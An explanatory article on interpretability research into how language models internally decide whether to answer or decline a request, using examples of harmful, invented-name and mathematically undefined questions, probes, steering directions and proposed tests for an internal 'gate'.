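# Internal gates in language models: how a model decides whether to answer a request

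## How a language model turns a request into its first word

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and a chat assistant is one that has been trained further on conversations. The assistant usually answers what a user asks, but sometimes it declines. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, will not write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the same model apologises that it can find no record of him, since he is an invented person. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of that model's internal workings, describes both cases. The expression 84 ÷ 0 has no value, and a model should point this out, but *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) reports that models often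 answer such questions anyway, for instance by giving 0 for the undefined cotangent of −540°.

The three refusals look much alike to a user. It is less clear that one kind of internal judgement, a gate that controls whether the model answers at all, causes all three. The answer depends on what happens between the end of the request and the first word of the reply.

### From text to a score for every token

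The request "What is 84 ÷ 0?" enters the network as a row of tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba and one of the models Du and Hu examined, has a vocabulary of 151,669 entries, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

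Qwen3-8B has 36 layers. Each contains 32 attention heads and, after them, a feed-forward layer. If h is the vector at some position before a layer, the vector after it is

h′ = h + a + f,

where a is the sum of what the heads write and f is what the feed-forward layer writes after reading h + a. (A rescaling step before each component does not change the picture.) No layer overwrites the vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream once a layer has added it, unless a later layer subtracts it again.

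Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the position of the "0" computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. It applies a linear transformation to the vector at each of these positions, which keeps only a small part of the vector, often 64 or 128 dimensions. It then adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at the "0". If most of the weight falls on the division sign, the vector at the "0" now contains the information that this zero is a divisor.

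A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It compares the vector there with a large number of learned patterns and, for each pattern that matches, adds a learned vector in proportion to the match. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) compare this to a memory lookup, with the patterns as keys and the added vectors as the stored values. For example, a pattern for "zero as divisor" could trigger a vector that marks the expression as undefined. Such a pattern exists only if training produces it, and only experiments on actual models can show whether it did.

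Attention heads cannot read from later tokens, so the vector at "84" contains no information about the zero that follows. The network could first detect that the division is impossible at the "0". The corresponding position in the request about Batkin is the surname. In the request for a cleaning advertisement, it is "ammonia", because Claude 3.5 Haiku readily writes an advertisement for either substance alone.

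After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these next-token scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary had just three tokens, "Undefined", "0" and "I", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the multiplication is linear, every head and feed-forward layer adds a share to each score, and Ferrando and colleagues describe how researchers use this to find the components responsible for a particular word.

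All of this happens before the model produces any output. By the time it does, the whole request has passed through every layer, and the heads at the final position have had access to all of it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that in a standard transformer, the type of network described here, components communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream. So if a judgement about the request affects the first word of the reply, it must leave some trace in the vector at the final position by the end of the last layer. Du and Hu look for recognition of impossible questions in the model's state before the reply begins.

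The software that runs the model then picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the row and runs the network again on the longer row. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. Because the first token becomes part of the input for the second, a reply that opens with an apology makes further words of apology likely. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues treat the score of the initial "I" as a stand-in for the initial decision to refuse. It is only a stand-in because the network runs again for each new token, and the model can change course in the middle of a reply.

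*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this design as the standard one behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5. Because outsiders cannot inspect the internal states of closed models, evidence about gates comes mostly from open models of modest size and from what developers publish about their own models.

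### The chat template and the assistant

A network that continues text has no built-in distinction between a user and an assistant, so a chat template supplies one. The template turns a conversation into a single row of tokens, with special markers for who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that different models use different markers, even when they are built on the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses the user's message between an opening and a closing marker, while Zephyr-7B puts a speaker label before each message. Many templates also add tokens after the user's text to open the assistant's turn, because without them the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

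These last tokens are convenient for studying gates. They come after the request, so their vectors can reflect all of it, and they are identical whether the user asked about ammonia, Batkin or division by zero. A researcher can compare the vectors at the same token across thousands of requests, and the differences will come from the requests rather than from the token.

Comparisons between models are less exact because models format conversations differently. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) lists some of the variation among recent templates. If the conversation has no system message (standing instructions that precede the user's text), the Granite-4.2 template opens it with an empty system turn, and the Apertus template inserts a default message that includes the date. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash comes with a separate encoding program instead of a template. The text leading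 up to the last token before the reply therefore differs somewhat among all three models.

The markers get their effect from training. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Instruction tuning continues the training on conversations in the template's format, with examples of the replies the developers want, including refusals. Pretraining alone favours a plausible guess over an admission of ignorance, because in ordinary text a sport usually follows the words "plays the sport of". When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no chat markers, it continued with pickleball and a short description of the game. In the chat format, with the same weights, it gave the apology quoted at the start. Whatever produces the apology therefore depends on the chat format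 as well as the unfamiliar name.

This comparison within one tuned model doesn't show which parts of the mechanism existed before tuning. To find out, researchers have to compare a base model with the instruction-tuned model made from it, as Du and Hu do for six pairs.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its reply. Qwen3 models can work with or without them. In thinking mode, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes, the model writes its reasoning between two markers and then responds. In non-thinking mode, the software places an empty reasoning block at the start of the assistant's turn, and the model responds directly after it. The model generates reasoning tokens in the same way as other tokens, with each one going back in as input. In thinking mode, however, the first token begins the reasoning instead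 of the reply, so a decision about whether to answer could form either during the pass over the request or in the written steps.

Several groups have looked for decisions at the earlier point using a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's internal states. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studies how models choose whether to call an external tool. In two models and on two benchmarks, probes predicted this choice with over 90 per cent accuracy before the first reasoning token. Shifting the internal state at that point also changed what the models did, which suggests that the signal has some influence on the choice. For refusals, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a probe on the first reasoning token separated eventual refusal from eventual compliance with an AUROC between 0.840 and 0.948, depending on the model. (AUROC is the chance that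 the probe ranks a randomly chosen refused case above a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The text of that first token reveals little about the outcome. For Phi-4-Reasoning, a probe on the internal state scored 0.897, while one given only the text scored 0.515.

Models do not always encode an answer before they write any reasoning, although *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that they do. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped models after each step of their reasoning and asked for the final answer. Accuracy was 0.14 after the second step, 0.27 after the third and 0.56 only after the complete chain. The decision whether to answer can also form late, although the results on tools and refusals fit the view that only working out the answer takes steps. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model whose task is to decide whether to intervene or hold back.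 Before the reasoning began, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a baseline that saw only the text, and the signal rose sharply near the end of the chain. In non-thinking mode, the AUROC at the same position in the prompt was 0.997. The moment before the first output token is therefore a sensible place to look for a gate in a reasoning model, but failing to find one there does not show that the model has none.

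### Directions and features

The vector at a token position is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Most work on gates treats a property such as "harmful" or "impossible" as a direction in that space along which the property varies. Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model's states average (4, 5) on impossible questions and (1, 1) on matched questions that have an answer. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the unit direction d = (0.6, 0.8).

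A new state's position along d is its projection, which is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For the state (2, 6), the projection is 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.0. The average for impossible questions projects to 6.4 and the average for answerable ones to 1.4, so this state lies close to the impossible questions. The state (3, 1) projects to 2.6 and lies nearer to the answerable ones. Du and Hu also base their impossibility direction on a difference of averages, but they first remove much of what answerable questions have in common. Because all layers share one stream, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) observes, a direction found at one layer can also be meaningful at others.

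Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite. The direction e = (0.8, −0.6) has a cosine of 0 with d, because 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Moving the state (2, 6) five units along e takes it to (6, 3), and its projection on d is still 3.6 + 2.4 = 6.0. A component that reads only along e would respond to this move but not to any change along d. Similarly, a model could represent a question as impossible without affecting its machinery for refusing harmful requests, if that machinery reads only along a perpendicular direction.

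Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 1/64, or 0.016, in size. Du and Hu compare their impossibility direction with one for refusing harmful requests and get cosines that are small but 2 to 13 times their random baseline, so the two directions are only weakly related.

A feature is a property that the internal state encodes, such as "the text mentions a weapon" or "this name is unfamiliar". Features do not correspond one-to-one with neurons, the individual units of a feed-forward layer, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This seems to be partly because models represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. A plane can hold only two perpendicular directions. It can hold three at angles of 120 degrees, but each then has a cosine of −0.5 with the others. In thousands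 of dimensions, a very large number of directions can be almost perpendicular, with cosines much closer to zero.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating them again. It is a small second network that researchers train on a model's internal states. One half turns a state into a much longer list of numbers. The other half rebuilds the state as a sum of learned directions, one for each number in the list. In the basic form, training minimises

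(error of the rebuilt state)² + λ × (sum of the numbers in the list),

where none of the numbers is negative and the constant λ sets how strongly the second term counts. That term pushes most of the numbers to zero for any given token. Each entry in the list is then a candidate feature, and researchers label it by going through the texts that activate it most. Lindsey and colleagues use a relative of this tool with 30 million features, the cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It learns to reproduce the output of the feed-forward layers, so that researchers can trace how one feature promotes or suppresses another on the way to a word. It does not replace the attention heads, and Lindsey and colleagues judge that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

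The labels given to features are interpretations, and they can overstate what a feature represents. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) tracked a signal for whether a sentence is coherent. The signal was weak or absent in the embeddings, grew from layer to layer, and best predicted the model's own verdict in layers 17 and 18. A small set of sparse autoencoder features also changed along with the human labels. The paper does not call these features the model's concept of impossibility, because the same activity could reflect a more general response to violated expectations.

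## What an internal gate is and how it differs from retrieving an answer

Some computer programs have a visible gate in their source code. For example, SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, has a function that computes the curl, an operation from vector calculus. Before computing anything, the function checks whether its input is the kind of object that has a curl. A language model may contain something similar, but its rules are stored in billions of learned numbers, which are harder to read than code.

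### The curl of a scalar field

A vector field attaches an arrow to every point in space, like a map of the wind. A scalar field attaches a single number, such as a temperature. The curl measures how a vector field circulates around each point. For a field with components (P, Q, R), it is

curl (P, Q, R) = (∂R/∂y − ∂Q/∂z, ∂P/∂z − ∂R/∂x, ∂Q/∂x − ∂P/∂y),

where ∂R/∂y is the rate at which R changes with y while x and z stay fixed. Purdue University's *Lesson 30*, a set of calculus notes, applies this to the field (−y, x, 0). The first two components of the curl come to 0 − 0. The third is 1 − (−1) = 2, so the curl is (0, 0, 2). The arrows of this field run anticlockwise around the origin, and a log floating there would turn without drifting.

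The expression x² + y² + z² gives one number at each point. It has no curl because it has no components P, Q and R to put into the formula. Purdue University marks the curl of any scalar function as an operation that makes no sense.

A model might wrongly answer zero. Every smooth scalar field has a gradient, the vector field made of its three rates of change, which here is (2x, 2y, 2z). The curl of a gradient is always zero because each component subtracts two second derivatives that differ only in the order of differentiation, which doesn't matter for smooth functions. Textbooks repeat this identity in wording close to that of the request, so a model that completes the familiar sentence answers a question about the gradient instead of the scalar field. Zero is also a valid value for a curl, so it does not mean "undefined". In SymPy's *Docstrings for basic field functions*, the field (yz,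 xz, xy), which is the gradient of xyz, has curl 0.

If a user passes x² + y² + z² to the same function, SymPy stops with the error "A Vector must be supplied". The check tests only the input's type and contains no information about the value of any curl. Even the number 0 fails it, although the zero vector field passes and has curl zero.

Without the check, the program would crash on x² + y² + z² rather than return a curl, because the next lines take the dot product of the input with each axis, and a scalar expression doesn't support that operation. A language model has no equivalent of this crash. The softmax always gives some token the highest probability, so if nothing leads the model to decline, it will produce an answer such as 0.

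### Four conditions and a toy formula

An internal state of a language model is a gate if it meets four conditions:

1. The model computes the state from the request, so its value depends on what the user asked.
2. The state has its value before the answer begins.
3. Changing this state alone switches the model between answering and declining.
4. The same state has this effect across many contents, for example curls, quotients and matrix inverses.

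The first condition rules out a fixed tendency to apologise, which would be the same for every request. The second rules out a model that starts to answer, notices a problem and corrects itself. In a reasoning model, the answer begins after the reasoning, so a state that forms during the written steps can still qualify. The third rules out merely recognising that a request is impossible. The models that Du and Hu studied carry a signal of impossibility before they reply, but often answer anyway. The fourth rules out a stored fact about one operation.

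An early judgement can meet the first two conditions without being a gate. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) studied small models that had learned to solve synthetic school mathematics problems. It used probes to read from the models' internal states whether they treated a quantity as ready to compute. In many wrong solutions, the model's state marked a quantity as ready when it was not, and the probes could detect some of these mistakes before the first solution step. A similar mistake would be to treat the scalar x² + y² + z² as ready for the curl formula, which needs a vector field. But predicting a mistake from a state does not show that changing the state would prevent it, which the third condition requires.

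A toy formula puts the definition in numbers. Let **a** be the list of next-token scores that the model would have if it answered, and **d** the list it would have if it declined. The scores that go into the softmax are

**z** = (1 − g) **a** + g **d**,

where g, the gate, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the user asks for the curl of x² + y² + z² and only three tokens are possible: "0", an opening bracket (the start of a vector such as (2x, 2y, 2z)) and "Undefined". Let **a** = (3, 2, 0) and **d** = (0, 0, 4). With g = 0.2 the scores are (2.4, 1.6, 0.8), and "0" has a probability of 0.61. With g = 0.8 they are (0.6, 0.4, 3.2), and "Undefined" has a probability of 0.88. The changeover comes at g = 3/7, or about 0.43. The value of g carries no information about which answer the model would have given, since that information is all in **a**.

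The gate in turn depends on recognition. Let p be the projection of the internal state onto a direction that separates impossible from answerable questions, and let

g = 1 / (1 + e^−(kp − b)).

Here k sets the strength of the routing and b sets how much evidence the gate needs. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, p averaged 6.4 for impossible questions and 1.4 for answerable ones. With k = 2 and b = 7.8, g is 0.99 for the first group and 0.01 for the second, so the model declines only the impossible questions. With k = 0.2, p is still 6.4 on impossible questions, but g is about 0.001 and the model answers "0". A probe that reads p would distinguish impossible questions from answerable ones equally well in both models.

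*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) builds a gate of this kind. A probe estimates, once per prompt, the probability that the request is harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software adds a fixed multiple of a refusal direction to the model's activity at several layers for the whole reply. The probe and the intervention use different directions, so recognition and routing are separate by design. Because researchers installed this gate from outside, it is not evidence that training produces one. The gate adds to the scores for declining instead of multiplying the scores for an answer. Additive and multiplicative gates can both satisfy the four conditions, but they differ in how easily a strong answer can override them.

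Engineers also use the word "gate" for two standard components that are not gates in this sense. In a gated feed-forward layer, which Qwen3-8B and most recent models have, each hidden unit outputs the product of two numbers, one of which scales the other. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has several alternative feed-forward blocks, and a small router sends each token's vector to the few blocks that score highest for it. Both mechanisms select which computation takes place at every token, including tokens in the middle of a refusal, and have no special connection to whether the model answers. A unit in one of these components would count as an internal gate if it switched the model between answering and declining across requests with many different contents.

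### How a model retrieves a fact

The toy formula takes the answer scores **a** as given. Content retrieval produces these scores, and researchers have studied it most closely for simple facts. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". In this example, "Beats Music" is the subject, ownership is the relation and "Apple" is the attribute. The paper identifies three stages in how the models retrieve the attribute.

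In the first stage, the early feed-forward layers enrich the subject by adding information about many of its attributes at the last token of its name. To see this, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the vector at that position and listed the highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Cancelling the early feed-forward layers reduced this share by about 88 per cent on average, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent. In a prompt like the one about Beats Music, this stage cannot depend on the relation, because the relation comes after the subject and attention does not reach later tokens.

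The relation then passes to the last position of the prompt, and after that the model extracts the attribute. Geva and colleagues established this order by blocking attention from the last position to chosen tokens over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the tokens outside the subject lowered the probability of the predicted word by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60 per cent, and did so in later layers. Attention heads do most of the extraction. In GPT-2, for 68.2 per cent of the prompts, the eventual prediction was the top-ranked token in the attention heads' contribution at the last position in at least one layer. The same token had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. The heads therefore select one attribute from many rather than just copying the most prominent one.

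Later work broadly supports this account but corrects some details. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that GPT and Llama models fit the account, but that in Qwen-based models early attention contributes more to recall than the feed-forward layers do. Their main comparison uses models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and their methods gave conflicting results. In the Qwen-based models, restoring early attention in a corrupted run had a large effect, but severing it had little. Their finding relies on a third test, which blocks each component's output entirely.

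In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject for the model to get a fact right. To test a layer on the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they fed the layer activity from the same prompt about Bill Gates and checked whether the model still produced "German". In most cases, no single layer was responsible for a fact. The necessary path had an average of 5.91 steps in Llama 3.1 8B, counting the embedding, and 7.97 in Qwen3-8B, where it usually skipped layers. For 80.1 per cent of the prompts in Llama and 82.7 per cent in Qwen, they also found a second path, usually longer and deeper, that could retrieve the fact. It is unclear whether an undisturbed model ever uses these second paths, but they seriously complicate experiments that break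 retrieval to see what the model does next, because the model may still retrieve the fact.

The final selection appears to work partly by adding up evidence. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a network with one attention layer can recall facts using one head that reads the relation and another that reads the subject and filters out attributes belonging to other subjects. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that several mechanisms in trained models contribute additively to recall. It also reports that researchers can isolate the relation information at the final token and transplant it into another prompt.

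Geva and colleagues and Hochman and colleagues both kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. Their results therefore describe successful retrieval and don't show how a model declines or what happens when it has nothing to retrieve.

### Three accounts of why a model declines

Suppose a model replies that x² + y² + z² has no curl. Three possible explanations for the reply resemble three designs for systems that can withhold a prediction, which researchers were already studying in 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys these systems. The first two designs combine a predictor h with a rejector r. In a separated design, the rejector uses only the input x, and the system outputs the prediction h(x) if r(x) is positive and nothing otherwise. In a dependent design, the rejector r(x, h) also uses information from the predictor,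 such as its confidence. In an integrated design, a single model can output either a prediction or a rejection, without a distinct rejector.

An engineer chooses one of these designs in advance. A language model's weights all come from the same training, so it takes experiments to find out whether they contain a separable rejector. Language models also have more reasons to decline. The systems in the survey reject inputs that are ambiguous or unlike their training data, and an invented name such as Michael Batkin might count as unlike the training data. But a language model may also decline to compute the curl of x² + y² + z², which contains only familiar symbols but is undefined because the expression is a scalar. It may also decline to write an advertisement for mixing bleach and ammonia, which would be easy to write but would promote making a toxic gas.

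If a model has a separate gate, many detectors feed one shared state that controls whether the model answers. Training teaches a chat model to decline thousands of different requests in a few standard ways, and with a shared gate it would not have to learn a new link from each kind of request to a refusal. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) describes the most literal version of such a gate. In Qwen3-8B, a signal that detects sensitive content forms at layers 15 and 16, one attention head then writes a vector that steers towards refusal, and later heads amplify it. The evidence covers censorship of Chinese political topics and refusals of harmful requests, and the paper does not extend the claim to every behaviour that alignment training produces. An engineered system with a separate rejector can avoid running the predictor when it rejects an input. A transformer runs all its layers regardless,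 so even with a separate gate it may well still retrieve the answer, and a probe might find that answer in the internal states of a model that declines to give it.

"Division by zero is undefined" appears in countless textbooks, so a model could store it in the same way as the fact that Apple owns Beats Music. On this competition account, "undefined" is one more attribute that retrieval can extract, and the model needs no machinery beyond what recall already requires. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) gives the account some support. It studied facts that change with time in four open models, where a stated year determines which of several possible answers is correct, and found that the models select among the answers through two routes whose contributions add up. A scalar operand could favour "undefined" in much the same way as a year favours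 one answer over another. Competition also explains the wrong answer 0, since the identity about gradients may have the stronger association. It explains invented names less well, because nobody has written that Michael Batkin is unknown, and a model cannot store such a fact about every name that a user might make up.

**Failure of retrieval.** On this account, declining is the default reply, and an answer replaces it only when retrieval succeeds. *Find corresponding Sympy, SciPy, mpmath, or NumPy function*, from the open-source Wolfram Language program Mathics3, describes an analogous case, an implementation of the curl with rules for two and three dimensions only. No rule applies to a request in four dimensions, although no line of code marks it as invalid. This account explains refusals about invented names well, and the closest documented case is the default refusal that Lindsey and colleagues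 found for unknown names. It cannot explain why a model refuses to write the bleach advertisement, since the model has the material to write one. A transformer also always has some highest-scoring token, so "nothing found" can lead to a particular reply only if something in the network registers that retrieval was weak. If the state that registers this is set before the answer and works across many contents, it meets the definition of a gate. This account would then differ from the first account in the gate's input, which would be the result of retrieval and not the validity of the request.

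The three accounts make different predictions about what happens when researchers intervene:

| Intervention | Separate gate | Competition | Failure of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt retrieval of (0, 0, 2) for the curl of (−y, x, 0) | A wrong answer | The next strongest continuation, whatever it is | The model declines |
| Strengthen the candidate answer 0 for the curl of x² + y² + z² | The model still declines | The model answers 0 once it outscores "undefined" | The model answers 0 |
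| Weaken the word "undefined" for that same question | The model declines in other words | The model gives its next best answer | The model declines in other words |
| Take the state that accompanies declining on division by zero and add it to valid curl questions | The model declines them | No consistent effect | No effect, unless the state also weakens retrieval |

The second row doesn't always distinguish a gate from competition. In the toy formula, raising the answer score of "0" from 3 to 10 has almost no effect if g is 0.99, because only a hundredth of the score gets through. But if a gate works by addition, a high enough answer score can overcome it. If the gate adds 5 to the score of "Undefined" and leaves the other scores alone, an answer with a score of 10 wins, as competition predicts.

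The difficulty in the last row is that a steering vector could seem to switch the model from answering many mathematical questions to declining them when it only makes the word "undefined" more likely everywhere. A defender of competition can fairly ask that the intervention also produce refusals in other words, and that reversing it bring back sensible answers that differ from question to question, such as (0, 0, 2) for one field and (0, 0, 0) for another. A single vector that promotes one word could not supply those values.

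### Hard cases for the definition

To detect that x² + y² + z² has no curl, a model needs the fact that the curl takes a vector field, which it presumably retrieves much as it retrieves the owner of Beats Music. It must then classify the expression as a scalar and detect the mismatch. In SymPy, a programmer wrote the rule into the function, but in a language model the rule and the answers come from the same weights. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes the same feed-forward layers as both combining features and recalling facts, so the location of a computation cannot show whether it is part of a gate or part of retrieving an answer.

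The definition covers this case because it depends on what a state does, not on where its information comes from. Retrieving the rule is part of recognition. If the retrieved rule leads directly to the word "undefined", and only for the curl, competition is the right description. If rules about curls, quotients and matrix inverses all change one state, and that state controls whether the model answers, the state is a gate with retrieved inputs. Erasing the rule about the curl would not distinguish the two cases, because in both the model would stop declining curl questions but still decline division by zero. To distinguish them, researchers have to intervene on the shared state itself, after the model has applied the rule.

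Some replies both decline a request and answer it. For example, "A scalar field has no curl, although the curl of its gradient is zero" corrects the request and then supplies a value. The toy formula covers only the next token, so it cannot represent such a reply. An experiment therefore needs a rule for classifying whole replies, and the measured effect of a gate can depend on that rule.

The Wolfram Language does define the curl of a scalar. According to its documentation page *Curl*, the curl of a two-dimensional scalar field is a vector. The page's three-dimensional example is x² + y² + z² itself, whose curl is a three-by-three array built from the rates of change 2x, 2y and 2z. Taking the curl of that array gives a scalar again, the sum of the second derivatives, which is 6. In a Purdue University course, a scalar field has no curl, but the similar phrase "scalar curl" refers to the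 single number ∂Q/∂x − ∂P/∂y for a two-dimensional vector field (P, Q), which is 2 for (−y, x).

A state can meet all four conditions and still close on a question that has an answer under another convention. It would still be a gate, though a badly calibrated one, because the definition concerns control over answering, not correctness. A well-calibrated gate would have to depend on the convention as well as the operand. Researchers could test this by asking for the curl of x² + y² + z² twice, once for a first course in vector calculus and once for the Wolfram Language. A state that reacts only to a scalar after the word "curl" would close both times, while one that reflects whether an answer exists would close only for the vector calculus course.

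## How researchers test whether a gate exists

Researchers have to infer from experiments whether a language model has a gate. Experiments that only read the model's internal states can show that it recognises an invalid operation. To find out whether this recognition controls the reply, researchers have to change those states and see what the model does.

### Matched requests and the direction between them

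Most experiments start from matched pairs of requests that differ in the property under study and in as little else as possible, such as "84 ÷ 0" and "84 ÷ 7". The choice of pair determines what a comparison can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Comparing it with its Italian translation picks out the parts that deal with language, but may miss the parts that recall the city because both prompts use them.

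The pair 84 ÷ 0 and 84 ÷ 7 is flawed because only the first contains a zero. A signal that separates them might reflect the digit rather than the invalid operation. Careful researchers therefore also include 0 ÷ 84, which contains a zero but has a value.

The following table gives invented two-dimensional states for four pairs. The score of a state is its projection onto the direction d = (0.6, 0.8).

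| Valid request | State | Score | Invalid request | State | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 ÷ 7 | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 84 ÷ 0 | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| Curl of (−y, x, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.2 | Curl of x² + y² + z² | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
| √9 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | √−9 in the real numbers | (5, 7) | 8.6 |
| Inverse of a matrix with determinant 2 | (2, 3) | 3.6 | Inverse of a matrix with determinant 0 | (2, 2) | 2.8 |

The valid states average (1, 1) and the invalid ones (4, 5). The first section derived d from these two averages. Their scores are 1.4 and 6.4, so a natural cut-off is 3.9, halfway between them. Suppose a new request, for the logarithm of 0, produces the state (4, 3). Its score is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, which is on the invalid side of the cut-off.

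A difference-of-means direction like d is one of the simplest probes. Other probes have weights trained to separate the training examples as well as possible, so they can more easily fit chance patterns in those examples.

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as its AUC (the AUROC of the first section), which here is the chance that an invalid request scores higher than a valid one. The invalid request scores higher in 15 of the table's 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. The exception is the matrix with determinant 0, which scores 2.8 against 3.6 for the matrix with determinant 2. This figure is biased upward because d comes from the same eight states. A fair test would use requests that weren't used to find d.

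### Why a good probe is not a gate

A probe is itself a small trained model, so it may succeed by learning the task instead of reading the result from the larger model's states. To measure how easily this happens, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. A probe with one hidden layer and a linear probe did about equally well on the parts of speech, with 97.3 and 97.2 per cent accuracy, but on the random labels the first reached 92.8 per cent and the second 71.2. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two accuracies its selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26.0 for the linear one.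 The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe with low selectivity may have relied on spurious features.

Controls that assign random labels to words suit probes for properties of words, but Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that it is less clear how to apply the idea to whole sentences. Research on gates faces this problem because it deals with whole requests. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control for probes that predict whether copying a state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often from early positions in the chain, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263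 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For invalid operations, an equivalent control would shuffle labels within each kind of operation, so that a probe could not beat it just by telling division apart from the curl.

Small datasets make high accuracy even easier to reach. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained linear classifiers on Qwen3-8B's states for 48 prompts, half about politically sensitive Chinese topics and half matched controls. The classifiers were 100 per cent accurate on these prompts at every layer examined, and from layer 3 onwards they were just as accurate when Frank shuffled the labels at random. Each state has 4,096 dimensions, and a flat boundary in a space that large can divide 48 points in almost any way.

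Only testing on a held-out category distinguished real labels from shuffled ones. The probe is trained on five of the six topics, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and then classifies prompts about the sixth, such as Tiananmen. *How Alignment Routes*, by the same author, reports 91 to 100 per cent accuracy for real labels and chance level for shuffled ones. This is good evidence that the models represent political sensitivity in general, but the exact figures are less certain because some held-out categories had only two prompts and Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. The choice of layer made little difference for most models, but accuracy for GLM-4-9B was 94.8 per cent at the best layer and averaged only 78.8 per cent over a range of layers fixed in advance. Researchers studying invalid operations could similarly train a probe on division, roots and matrix inverses and test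 it on the curl.

Information that a network encodes may have no effect on its behaviour. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from a network trained on this data with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors with which the networks started. With random starting vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a further experiment with artificial strings, the networks encoded the presence of a letter that the researchers had inserted at random. A language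 model could likewise encode the zero in 84 ÷ 0 without using it to decide whether to answer.

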